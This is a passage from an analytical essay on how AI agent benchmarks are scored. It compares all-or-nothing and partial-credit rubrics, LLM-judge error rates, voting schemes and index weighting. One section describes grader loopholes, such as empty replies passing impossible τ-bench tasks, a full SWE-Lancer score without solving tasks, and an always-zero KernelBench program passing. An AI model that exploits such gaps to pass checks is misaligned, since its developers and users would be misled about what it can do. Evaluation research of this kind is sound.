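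On the other hand, the 518 notes picked the right restaurant, ruled out the alternatives, respected both allergies and kept to the schedule. Naming another file wouldn't change the choice of restaurant. The criterion is also stricter than the request, since the user wanted to know which files the agent used, but the rubric requires five particular files. An agent that settled the budget and timing with three files, and named those three, would have done what the user asked and still failed. Koc and colleagues point out that their counts can't show which files an agent read, so the counts can't be used to work out how many of the 518 notes failed despite naming every file the agent used.

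Requiring sources is therefore easy to defend, but failing the whole task over one missing source is harder to defend. The criterion could instead accept any set of current files that supports the decision. Researchers could test whether the stricter version is necessary by showing users some of the 518 notes and asking whether they would reject them. The notes suit this test because each failed exactly one criterion.

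The answer would matter beyond this task. ShellBench has 87 criteria that ask for sources, spread over 77 of its 100 tasks.

Other criteria are much harder to call optional. In a task about freight charges, 340 of 846 attempts failed a criterion that forbids recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or a payment for May that includes June's charges. Each of those mistakes could cost the user money. But Koc and colleagues also list the ten safety criteria that agents failed most often on a set of public tasks, and an agent can fail five of them just by leaving something out. One of these requires the agent to name the right contact for a change to a client call. Whether leaving out the contact makes the work unusable depends on what the user already knows.

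### Work that passes every check

In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether code that passes automatic tests is ready to use. In METR's *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and the researchers ran the tests that the projects' developers had written. The agent passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time (± 19 percentage points).

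The researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand for five kinds of fault: wrong core functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and other code quality problems. They counted a submission as ready only if it had none of these faults, so their review was a short all-or-nothing rubric, and none of the 15 passed.

Four of those submissions had passed every automatic test. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, and three had poor documentation. Reviewers found that the core functionality was wrong in one. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each submission, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do a task from scratch. They describe the repair times as very rough, and the sample is tiny. The model is old, and the agent's software was basic.

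Whether a rubric is complete depends on the user. METR's study used mature projects with hundreds of contributors, where poor documentation is a good reason to reject a change. Someone writing a script for personal use might not care about documentation. A rubric that is complete for the mature projects would contain unnecessary criteria for the personal script, so a single all-pass rate can't estimate the share of work that is usable for both kinds of user.

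Results for newer models show how much the choice of tests can affect scores. On SlopCodeBench, where agents extend their own programs over a series of checkpoints, Orlanski reports that Claude Opus 4.6 passed the core tests at 53.8% of checkpoints but every test at only 21.5%. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the figures were 51.6% and 23.7%. Counting only the core tests would have more than doubled both agents' scores. Opus 4.6 had the best core score of the six models and also the most verbose code, a fault that neither set of tests would catch.

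Some benchmarks' checks have passed work that achieved nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for finding such problems. It covers task validity (whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the ability it is meant to test) and outcome validity (whether a passing grade means that the agent succeeded). Of the ten popular benchmarks assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

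Zhu and colleagues give an example from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark that compares the final database with a goal state. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing but send empty replies passes these tasks. Such an agent succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on the SWE-Lancer benchmark without solving any tasks.

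Gaps in the tests of KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, raised agents' measured success rate by 31 percentage points. Its grader runs the agent's program and a correct one on random inputs and compares the outputs. This catches a mistake only if the inputs make the outputs differ. For example, the function ReLU returns 0 for every negative number, so a program that always returns 0 would pass if all the inputs were negative.

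Careful human review doesn't catch every grading error. People had checked the tests in SWE-bench Verified by hand, but Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found wrong fixes passing on 5.2% of its tasks. Those errors left 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

All of these benchmarks grade tasks as passed or failed, but that strict rule didn't expose the missing checks. Partial credit wouldn't have exposed them either, because work that passes every check gets full marks under both rules. Long rubrics can have gaps too, as in the INTERLOCK payroll attempt that passed all 29 criteria with the wrong tax rate. Missing checks are a more serious problem for all-or-nothing scoring, though, because its supporters present a pass as evidence that the work is ready to use.

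### How judge errors multiply

Suppose an agent writes a perfect version of Harvey's Crestview memo, which has 57 criteria. If the judge wrongly fails a share f of the criteria that the work meets, and its mistakes are independent, then:

chance that a perfect memo passes = (1 − f)^57

The memo passes 56% of the time with an error rate of 1%, and 32% of the time with an error rate of 2%. The table compares these pass rates with those for rubrics of 5 and 13 criteria, the shortest and longest in ShellBench.

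| Met criteria that the judge wrongly fails | 5 criteria | 13 criteria | 57 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 88% | 56% |
| 2% | 90% | 77% | 32% |
| 4% | 82% | 59% | 10% |

Under partial credit, the same memo would average 99%, 98% or 96%, whatever the length of the rubric. A judge accurate enough for partial credit can therefore be far too inaccurate for all-or-nothing scoring. Adding criteria makes a rubric more complete, but it also gives the judge more chances to fail good work.

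Wrongly passing unmet criteria matters most for nearly perfect work. The judge has to make only one such error to pass a memo that misses one criterion, but five to pass a memo that misses five. Suppose 20 out of 100 memos are perfect, 40 miss one criterion and 40 miss at least five. The judge wrongly fails 1% of met criteria and wrongly passes 16% of unmet ones. It will pass about 11 of the perfect memos and about four that miss one criterion. The measured all-pass rate is then 15% instead of 20%, and about a quarter of the memos that pass are incomplete.

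A law firm using these scores would underestimate how often the agent does perfect work, and it couldn't rely on a memo just because the memo had passed.

### ShellBench's check against human graders

Koc and colleagues compared ShellBench's judge with people who graded 290 verdicts without seeing the judge's answer. Of these, 278 had either a majority human verdict or a single human verdict, which the researchers used as the reference.

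| Judge's verdict | People said the criterion was met | People said it was not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 186 | 12 | 198 |
| Fail | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 202 | 76 | 278 |

The judge agreed with people on 250 of the 278 verdicts (89.9%). People confirmed 94% of its passes but only 80% of its fails. It failed 16 of the 202 criteria that people considered met (8%) and passed 12 of the 76 that they considered unmet (16%).

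The 8% error rate probably doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, though it would be very damaging if it did. Koc and colleagues used a stratified sample, grouping the verdicts by type of criterion and by the judge's decision, then drawing some from each group. The proportion of fails in the sample can therefore be quite different from the proportion in ShellBench, which affects the error rates calculated from the columns.

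ShellBench's results also suggest that 8% is too high. If the judge wrongly failed 8% of met criteria independently, a perfect agent would pass fewer than 60% of the tasks, even counting the ten graded by ordinary code. But GPT-6 Astra in the Pi harness passed 65.3% of attempts. Either the judge makes fewer mistakes than the sample suggests, or its mistakes are concentrated in a few criteria.

The researchers did not compare whole-task grades, so the share of tasks that the judge graded correctly could be higher or lower than 89.9%. A wrong verdict on one criterion has no effect on the task's grade if the judge marks another criterion as failed. But a task with eight criteria gives the judge eight chances to make a mistake that changes the grade. To measure the accuracy of task grades directly, people would have to grade complete submissions.

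Measuring a very low error rate takes a lot of human grading. If people checked 300 randomly chosen criteria that the work had met, and found that the judge had passed all of them, they could be about 95% confident that its rate of wrong fails was below 1%. With a 57-criterion rubric, a 1% rate would still fail nearly half of all perfect memos. Showing that the rate was below 0.1%, where 94% of perfect memos would pass, would take about 3,000 such criteria with no wrong fails.

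People may not agree closely enough for such a test to work. SLR-Eval's two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of their judgments, and at that rate they would disagree on about six criteria in a 57-criterion rubric. Some of those disagreements would come from careless mistakes, but a better judge can't fix the ones that come from vague criteria with no clear right answer.

### Repairs to LAB's private tasks

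Good work can also fail because of faults in the rubric or in the software around the judge. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) describes several repairs to the version of Harvey's benchmark with 120 private tasks.

Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could satisfy and replaced one source document that didn't match its task. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a single impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible to pass, so the 17 criteria ruled out a pass on at most 14% of the tasks, and on fewer if some criteria belonged to the same task. Under partial credit, the effect would have been slight, because the 17 were about 0.3% of the benchmark's roughly 6,600 criteria (about 55 per task).

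Another fault hid correct work from the judges. Lawyers often propose contract edits as tracked changes, which mark inserted and deleted text in a Word file. The software that prepared files for the judges removed these marks, so the judges couldn't properly assess an agent's edits against the criteria. Vals AI fixed the bug, and Harvey's public code now includes the fix. The new version also lets judges see Word comments and corrects a problem with folder names that could stop a finished document from reaching the judges.

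A reference solution can help find such faults before a benchmark is released. If an expert's memo fails a criterion, the memo is wrong, the criterion is impossible or the judge lacks the relevant evidence. Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend that a benchmark's developers supply an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. ShellBench's dinner task comes with a reference note that passes all nine criteria, so its rubric can at least be satisfied.

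The grading software can also add requirements that aren't in the rubric. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) explains that its version accepted a document only if the agent had saved it under the exact file name in the request, while Harvey's original software allowed small differences. The exact-name rule was in effect an extra criterion on every task. It makes sense if another program has to find the file, but a lawyer could open a memo with a slightly different name.

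### Combining several judges

Benchmarks can reduce the effect of one judge's mistakes by using several judges. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) averages several gradings of each attempt by models from different families, to prevent bias such as a judge favouring one style of work. Vals AI calculates a separate all-pass rate for each of two judges, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and uses the average as the final score. Artificial Analysis launched its version of the benchmark with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the only judge, after comparing it with a panel of leading models.

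Vals AI's scores show that its two judges don't always agree. Each agent gets 240 verdicts, one from each judge on each of the 120 tasks. The highest score, 27.08%, corresponds to 65 passes. Since 65 is odd, the judges can't have passed exactly the same tasks.

How a benchmark combines verdicts can matter more than the number of judges. The table shows the average score of a perfect 57-criterion memo, assuming the judges make mistakes independently.

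| How the benchmark combines verdicts | Each judge wrongly fails 1% of met criteria | Each judge wrongly fails 2% |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 56% | 32% |
| Two judges, averaging their task grades | 56% | 32% |
| Two judges, both of whom must pass every criterion | 32% | 10% |
| Three judges, majority vote on the task | 60% | 24% |
| Three judges, majority vote on each criterion | 98% | 93% |

Averaging two task grades makes the result less dependent on one judge's habits, but it doesn't stop perfect work from losing credit. Voting on the whole task can make that problem worse. At an error rate of 2%, each judge fails the perfect memo more often than not, so the majority is usually wrong. Voting on each criterion works much better because a mistake affects the result only if two judges make it.

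When calculating criterion pass rates, Vals AI used to count a criterion as passed only if both judges passed it. It now averages the two judges' pass rates, which gives higher figures, so part of the difference between an old and a new criterion pass rate can come from this change.

Real judges don't make independent mistakes, so the last row of the table is too optimistic. When software hides tracked changes, every judge misses them. Models can also share a tendency to be too lenient. AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, had 14 language models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that the judges accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Judging feedback on code differs from checking a legal memo, but the result shows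 how a judge can look accurate when most of the work is good.

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* found that a majority vote among the judges helps, but that a lower threshold for rejection handles missing data better. Rejecting an item if at least four of the 14 judges objected to it reduced the maximum error to 2.8%. A calculation shows why a low threshold helps. If each of 14 independent judges has a 25% chance of noticing a mistake, a majority will notice it only about 1% of the time, but at least four will notice it 48% of the time. The low threshold also does little harm to good work. If each judge wrongly objects to 4% of met criteria, a perfect memo with 57 criteria still passes about 90% of the time, compared with 10% for a single judge.

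The best voting rule therefore depends on which mistakes the judges tend to make, and finding that out requires human verdicts. AICET reduced the maximum error further, to 1.2%, with a statistical correction based on about 200 hours of human annotation.

Using several judges is expensive, since three judges grading 6,600 criteria would produce nearly 20,000 verdicts for each agent tested. *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026) found that grading in batches and using open models could cut the cost of judging about tenfold. However, cheaper judges may not give the same verdicts.

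*AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) compared two juries of five models each, one made up of large open-weight models and the other of small ones. Both graded the same work by four agents, mostly on science and mathematics tasks. A criterion passed if at least three of the five jurors passed it. The small models cost about 97% less.

| | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
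| Criteria that split the jury 4–1 | 18% | 32% |
| Criteria that split the jury 3–2 | 9% | 31% |

The two juries agreed on 84% of criteria on average, with a range of 76% to 90% depending on the agent. The small models' verdicts were also more fragile, because a 3–2 decision changes if one juror in the majority switches.

Even so, both juries gave exactly the same score to 70% to 87% of each agent's tasks. This is limited evidence about all-or-nothing scoring, because the study added up the weights of the passed criteria, so a criterion that only one jury passed could offset another that only the other jury passed. Its rubrics were also short, with about two and a half criteria per task, and ordinary code graded some of those. If two juries disagreed on 16% of the criteria in a 57-criterion rubric, they would disagree on about nine criteria per task.

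The study has no human verdicts to show which jury was right, as Looram and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples shows why agreement among judges isn't enough to settle this. In an algebra task, a criterion required a particular proof about an object called γ, but the agent gave only general definitions. All five large models failed the answer, and one model's reasons included the agent's use of ω instead of γ. The missing proof justified failing the criterion, but the choice of letter makes no difference to the mathematics. Two of the small models passed the answer on the grounds that the definitions were enough.

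Looram and colleagues also warn that a jury can't make up for a rubric that doesn't match the request. In the dinner task, if the agent had used only three of the five files on the list, a perfectly accurate jury would still fail a note that named every file the agent used.

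## Whether the two rules rank agents differently

The two rules can rank agents in opposite orders, but on real leaderboards the rankings mostly match. Agents that meet the most criteria also tend to complete the most tasks, and most changes in order are between neighbouring agents with very close scores. The rules differ much more in the score gaps between agents, which matter when several benchmarks are averaged.

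### LAB scores under both rules

Vals AI calculates both averages from the same runs of LAB, Harvey's legal benchmark. On 19 November 2026 its leaderboard covered 44 models, each tested on the 120 private tasks. The table shows the eight models whose two scores Vals AI charts side by side, ranked only against each other.

| Model | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate | Place by criteria | Place by all-pass rate |
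|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% | 2 | 4 |
| Wonder | 96.0% | 23.8% | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% | 4 | 5 |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.3% | 19.6% | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.8% | 17.5% | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | 8 | 8 |

Muse Ember moves from fifth by criteria to second by all-pass rate. On the full leaderboard, it ties for second with Muse Spark Open, which is outside the top five by criteria. The rest of the order hardly changes, and the two rules give the same order for 24 of the 28 possible pairs of agents.

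Muse Ember rises because the criteria it misses are concentrated in fewer tasks than Wonder Full's. On the tasks it fails, it meets about 94.1% of the criteria, compared with 95.0% for Wonder Full.

These changes in rank depend on very few tasks. Across both judges' verdicts, Muse Ember has 60 passes out of 240 and Wonder Full has 56, a difference equivalent to two tasks. Wonder leads Wonder Full by one verdict.

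All eight models pass more tasks than they would if criteria failed independently. LAB's public tasks average 60 criteria each. If those failed independently, Argon's criterion pass rate of 96.3% would give an all-pass rate of 10%. Its observed all-pass rate is 27%, which is what we would expect from about 35 independent criteria. This suggests that failures bunch together or that criteria overlap. Any difference in length between the private and public rubrics probably explains only a small part of the gap, since the predicted rate is still only 13% with 55 criteria, the median in Artificial Analysis' version of LAB.

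The easiest kinds of legal work also differ between the two rules. Averaged over all 44 models, energy and natural resources has the highest all-pass rate, at 30.5%, while intellectual property and corporate mergers have the highest criterion pass rates, both 94.8%. Shorter rubrics in energy law could cause this, but so could chance, since Artificial Analysis's version has only five tasks per practice area. Vals AI's set is the same size.

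### Wide gaps at the top, ties at the bottom

When Artificial Analysis launched its version of LAB in July 2026, it tested 28 models. These are the top five by all-pass rate:

| Model | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate | Tasks passed out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 7.5% | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.0% | 7.5% | 9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 90% or less | 6.7% | 8 |
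| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.1% | 5.0% | 6 |

Claude Fable 5 meets 2.5 percentage points more of the criteria than Claude Opus 4.8, but it passes nearly twice as many tasks. One pair of agents changes order between the two rules. MiniMax-M3 passes two more tasks than Claude Sonnet 5 but meets a smaller share of the criteria.

Under the independence formula, all-or-nothing scoring widens gaps at the top. The all-pass rate is pⁿ, so a small rise in p increases it by about n × pⁿ⁻¹ times that rise. With 35 criteria, an agent at 96% gains nearly nine percentage points in all-pass rate for each extra point in criterion pass rate, while an agent at 80% gains about 0.02 points.

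At the bottom of the July results, 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks. All-or-nothing scoring can't rank those 13 against each other, so 78 of the 378 possible pairs are tied. Partial credit can separate such models, since it would score an agent that meets 80% of the criteria above one that meets 30%, even though both would be expected to pass almost no tasks on rubrics this long.

A model that scores zero may still be able to complete some tasks of this kind. If its true all-pass rate were 2.5%, it would have about a 5% chance of failing all 120 tasks.

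### How much of the order could be chance

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work that an agent might do, and another sample would give different scores. For an all-pass rate a on m tasks, the standard error is:

standard error = √(a × (1 − a) / m)

Argon's 27.1% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 19% to 35%. The top eight models on the full leaderboard all score within that interval. The standard error is slightly overstated, because a task on which the two judges disagree gets half a point, but Argon's 2.1-point lead over Muse Ember is still far too small to settle first place.

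Partial credit may not reliably rank Argon above Muse Ember either. Vals AI reports averages, so any estimate of the error has to assume how much scores vary across tasks. If each model's partial-credit scores had a standard deviation of five percentage points, its criterion pass rate would have a standard error of about 0.46 points. The difference between two independent pass rates would have a standard error of about 0.65 points, and Argon leads by only 0.8.

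Dividing the tasks into groups increases the uncertainty. In Harvey's own first results, from May 2026, Grupen and colleagues reported all-pass rates of 7.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.1% for GPT-5.5. When they split the tasks into three equal groups of practice areas, a different model led each one. GPT-5.5 led in regulated and emerging-company work, for example, and Sonnet in privacy, tax and private-client work. They concluded that no single model is best for all legal work.

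That may be true, but these results are weak evidence for it. If the set had 120 tasks, like the private set that Vals AI uses, each group had 40 tasks and GPT-5.5 passed only two or three tasks in total. One or two more passes for another model could have changed which model led a group.

### Which rule separates agents better

The wide gaps that all-or-nothing scoring produces at the top are not necessarily more reliable, because the rule magnifies chance differences along with real ones. A gap's reliability depends on its size relative to its standard error.

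Suppose criteria are independent and equally hard, failures are rare, and two agents differ slightly in accuracy. If the agents fail an average of λ criteria per task, their all-pass rates are about e^(−λ). To detect the difference between them as reliably as partial credit does, all-or-nothing scoring needs more tasks, by a factor of about:

(e^λ − 1) / λ

| Failed criteria per task (λ) | All-pass rate | Tasks needed, compared with partial credit |
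|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.3 times as many |
| 1 | 37% | 1.7 times as many |
| 2 | 14% | 3.2 times as many |
| 3 | 5% | 6.4 times as many |
| 5 | 0.7% | 29 times as many |

When failures are rare, most failed tasks have only one missed criterion, so recording only that the task failed loses little information. When agents miss several criteria on most tasks, all-or-nothing scoring gives three misses the same score as six, while partial credit gives them different scores. Argon misses about two criteria per task on a 55-criterion rubric, so by this formula all-or-nothing scoring would need about three times as many tasks as partial credit.

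The advantage of partial credit can shrink or disappear when an agent's failures are concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose an agent normally meets 97% of criteria and completes 27% of tasks, but on one task in 50 it saves an unreadable file and fails every criterion. Its criterion pass rate falls to about 95.1%, while its all-pass rate falls only to 26.5%. On a benchmark of 120 tasks, chance variation in the number of unreadable files would by itself give the criterion pass rate a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with a gap of 1.7 points between first and eighth place in the Vals AI table.

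Partial credit can also miss an improvement in finished work, as it did when Claude Opus 4.8 overtook Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) provides a practical test with 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting invoices. The tasks have an average of 13.7 equally weighted criteria. Nine models attempted each task eight times, and the criterion pass rate uses three of those attempts. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

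| Model | Pass@1 | Criterion pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.5% [6.0–13.4] | 56.4% [52.7–60.2] |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.7% [4.9–11.0] | 52.6% [49.0–56.3] |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.4% [5.2–12.1] | 51.5% [47.6–55.4] |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.1% [2.1–6.6] | 48.0% [44.4–51.6] |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.0% [2.3–5.9] | 42.7% [39.1–46.5] |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.1% [2.3–6.0] | 40.8% [37.4–44.1] |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 2.9% [1.4–4.7] | 37.0% [33.7–40.3] |
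| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6% [1.2–4.3] | 32.4% [29.2–35.7] |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.2% [0.0–0.6] | 24.4% [21.5–27.3] |

Partial credit separates these models much better than Pass@1 does. The confidence intervals for 26 of the 36 pairs don't overlap under partial credit, compared with 15 pairs under Pass@1. For example, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are nearly 16 points apart under partial credit and their intervals don't overlap, but their Pass@1 intervals overlap considerably.

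One reason is that on 93 of the 160 tasks, no model succeeded in any attempt. Under all-or-nothing scoring, every model gets zero on those tasks, so they don't help rank the models. Benchek and colleagues deliberately kept the groups of tasks on which three strong models scored lowest, so this benchmark favours partial credit more than an easier one would.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

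Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a crude way to compare two agents, because much of the uncertainty in each average comes from the choice of tasks. If a benchmark happens to include unusually hard tasks, both agents' scores fall. Taking the difference between their scores on each task removes the variation they share.

Benchek and colleagues made this comparison for partial credit and found statistically significant differences for 34 of the 36 pairs. Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 have overlapping intervals, for instance, but their average difference of 3.8 points is significant.

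Partial credit did not establish an order between Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or between GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5. These are also the only two pairs whose ranking reverses under Pass@1, so the reversals give little reason to think that the scoring rule changed the true order.

Going by the published intervals, the margin of error for the difference between Muse Spark's and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would be about 5.3 points if the scores were unrelated. Comparing the two on each task reduces it to 4.0 points.

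Comparing agents task by task also helps under all-or-nothing scoring, but only tasks that one agent passes and the other fails are informative. Benchek and colleagues counted the tasks that one model passed at least once in eight attempts and another never passed. Claude Fable 5 passed 16 tasks that Muse Spark 1.1 never did, and Muse Spark passed 18 that Fable never did. This count puts Muse Spark slightly ahead, although Fable leads on both averages in the table. But if each of the 34 tasks were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 16 would occur about 86% of the time.

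Comparing agents on the same task also reduces the effect of a strict or lenient judge. In *K-Bench* (2026), a study of scientific requests that people had made to agents, three judges graded 1,602 runs by nine models. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, but their average marks differed by up to a full point. Comparing two models' marks from the same judge on the same task cancels out much of that difference. In the study, this also separated models that were next to each other in the ranking and whose overall averages had overlapped.

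A fixed pass mark doesn't have this protection, because judges can agree closely about which agent is better and still disagree about whether any agent is good enough to pass. *K-Bench* checked how many models averaged at least 8. Two of the judges had two models reaching that mark, and the third had none.

### Scoring the same runs again

The most direct way to test the effect of a scoring rule is to combine the same verdicts from the same runs in different ways. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) did this for the three benchmarks in its collection of agent results that had several verdicts per task. It compared agents' all-pass rates with their average share of checks passed, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical orders.

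| Benchmark | Agents | Checks per task | All-pass rate | Average share of checks passed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB, public tasks | 5 | 60 | 0.2% | 29.3% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench | 7 | 1.5 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany | 18 | 3.1 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 0.986 |

The two rules give very different scores but nearly the same ranking. With five agents, a rank correlation of 0.975 means that two agents tied under one rule and no pair swapped order.

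The LAB and τ²-bench results are less informative than they look. The LAB agents completed fewer than ten tasks between them, so a single extra pass could have changed an agent's rank. On τ²-bench, most tasks have only one or two checks, so the two rules are nearly the same. TheAgentCompany is the best test because it has 18 agents. Its correlation is equivalent to about seven swaps between neighbouring agents in the ranking. Krsteski and colleagues caution that, because there are so few agents, their comparisons describe these runs and are not general estimates.

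Correlations also tend to be higher when the agents vary widely in ability, because a much stronger agent usually ranks higher under any reasonable rule. Among the eight closely matched models in the Vals AI table, the same kind of correlation is 0.83.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found larger changes as the pass mark became stricter. Its 77 tasks are everyday requests, such as finding a backpack under $75 suitable for a full day's walking. A judge scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, and the overall score is their weighted average. To pass, an agent needs at least 85% overall and no part below 3. The researchers recalculated the pass rates of 19 combinations of model, harness and effort setting at different overall pass marks.

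| Overall score needed to pass | Runs that pass | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 0.916 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 0.909 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 0.902 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 0.823 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 0.753 |

The pass rate agrees less with the average score as the pass mark approaches 100%. Part of this drop in agreement is probably noise, because at a pass mark of 95% agents pass fewer than six tasks on average, and two agents pass none. The comparison also only approximates all-or-nothing scoring, since the judge gives graded marks instead of yes/no verdicts.

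One agent, GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code harness, ranks seventeenth by average score but eighth by pass rate, a difference too large for noise to be the obvious explanation. Even with a pass mark of 75%, it ties for tenth, so its low average must come from very low scores on the tasks it fails. In EverydayBench, an output in the wrong format scores 0 on every part, and a few such outputs would produce this pattern. Huang and colleagues don't say whether that happened. If it did, a user who could fix the formatting would learn more from the agent's pass rate than from its average score.

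Changing the weights of the criteria in partial-credit scoring can also change the ranking, though the effect varies. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking work, weights its criteria 1, 3, 5 or 10. When its developers tried three other scales, and then tripled the weight of each category of criteria in turn, no model moved by more than one place.

*RubricAtlas* (2026) grades research reports written by agents and divides its criteria into two tiers, "consensus" and "differentiating". Giving the tiers equal weight produced almost the same order as the main ranking (Kendall's τ = 0.96). Counting only the consensus criteria reduced τ to 0.60 and put GLM first instead of Claude. Dropping the differentiating criteria thus changed the order more than any switch between all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit did in Krsteski and colleagues' results, although the two studies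 used different correlation measures and agents.

### When an index mixes scoring rules

Many readers see one number that summarises several benchmarks. For example, version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the scoring method for each.

| Evaluation | Weight | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Rating from comparisons between pairs of models |
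| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Weighted partial credit, cancelled by a failed blocking check |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Pass@1 |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Pass@1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Pass@1 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Pass@1 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Partial credit, cancelled by a broken guardrail |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | All-pass rate |

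The difference between two models on the index is the sum of their differences on the evaluations, each multiplied by its weight:

difference on the index = w₁ × gap₁ + w₂ × gap₂ + … + w₉ × gap₉

If every model gets the same score on an evaluation, that evaluation doesn't affect the ranking, whatever its weight. Otherwise, its influence depends on its weight and on how widely the scores are spread, and the scoring rule affects that spread.

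LAB isn't part of the index, but its published scores show how large this effect can be. If an index gave LAB a weight of 15%, Gemini 4 Argon would gain 1.6 index points on GPT-6.2 Astra using all-pass rates from the Vals AI leaderboard, but less than 0.3 points using criterion pass rates from the same runs. With the same stated weight, LAB would have about six times as much influence on this comparison under the all-pass rule.

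The effect reverses among weak models. All-or-nothing scoring on LAB would add nothing to the differences between the 13 models that scored zero in July, while partial credit could separate them by several index points. With the same weight, the benchmark can therefore matter for ranking strong models but not weak ones, or the reverse, depending on the scoring rule.

The same question arises on a smaller scale for GDP.pdf, which makes up 5% of the index. *GDP.pdf* (2026) ranks models by all-pass rate, as Artificial Analysis does. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported all-pass rates of 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra, in first place, and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, in third. That gap accounts for 0.35 index points. The rubrics average about 13 criteria, so if criteria were independent, the corresponding criterion pass rates would be about 92% and 90%, and scoring by those rates would reduce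 the gap to less than 0.1 index points.

AA-Briefcase needs a further choice because its result is an Elo rating, a scale first used for chess players, and not a percentage. Raschka (2026), who lists index scores in a gallery of language models, gives the conversion as:

converted score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The formula converts that lead to five percentage points, which adds 0.75 points to the index. If the formula divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points, so the divisor affects the benchmark's influence as directly as the weight does.

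Category scores are also hard to compare with each other because their scales differ. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. The converted Elo rating makes up 60% of the knowledge work score, while the science score comes entirely from tests that a model passes or fails, so these scores don't show that the model is three times as good at knowledge work.

An index could reduce the problem by dividing each evaluation's scores by their standard deviation before averaging, so that equal weights would mean roughly equal influence. But adding or removing a few models would then change every model's score. Artificial Analysis has instead replaced evaluations over time. Version 4.1, announced in June, moved to harder versions of two benchmarks that "better separate frontier models" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Harder tasks can restore the spread among the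 leading models, but they also change how much each evaluation affects the ranking, even if its published weight stays the same.

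## What each rule rewards and penalises

Scoring rules influence how agents behave, because developers use scores to decide which changes to keep and often train models directly on rubric scores. The two rules give developers different incentives for improving an agent.

### The value of one more criterion

Suppose a rubric has n equally weighted criteria. Under partial credit, turning one failure into a pass always adds 1/n to the task's score. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it adds 1 if every other criterion passes and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the chance that all the others pass. If the criteria are independent and each of the others passes with probability p, that chance is pⁿ⁻¹. For a rubric with ten criteria:

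| Chance that each of the other nine passes | Value of the tenth under partial credit | Value under all-or-nothing scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.002 |

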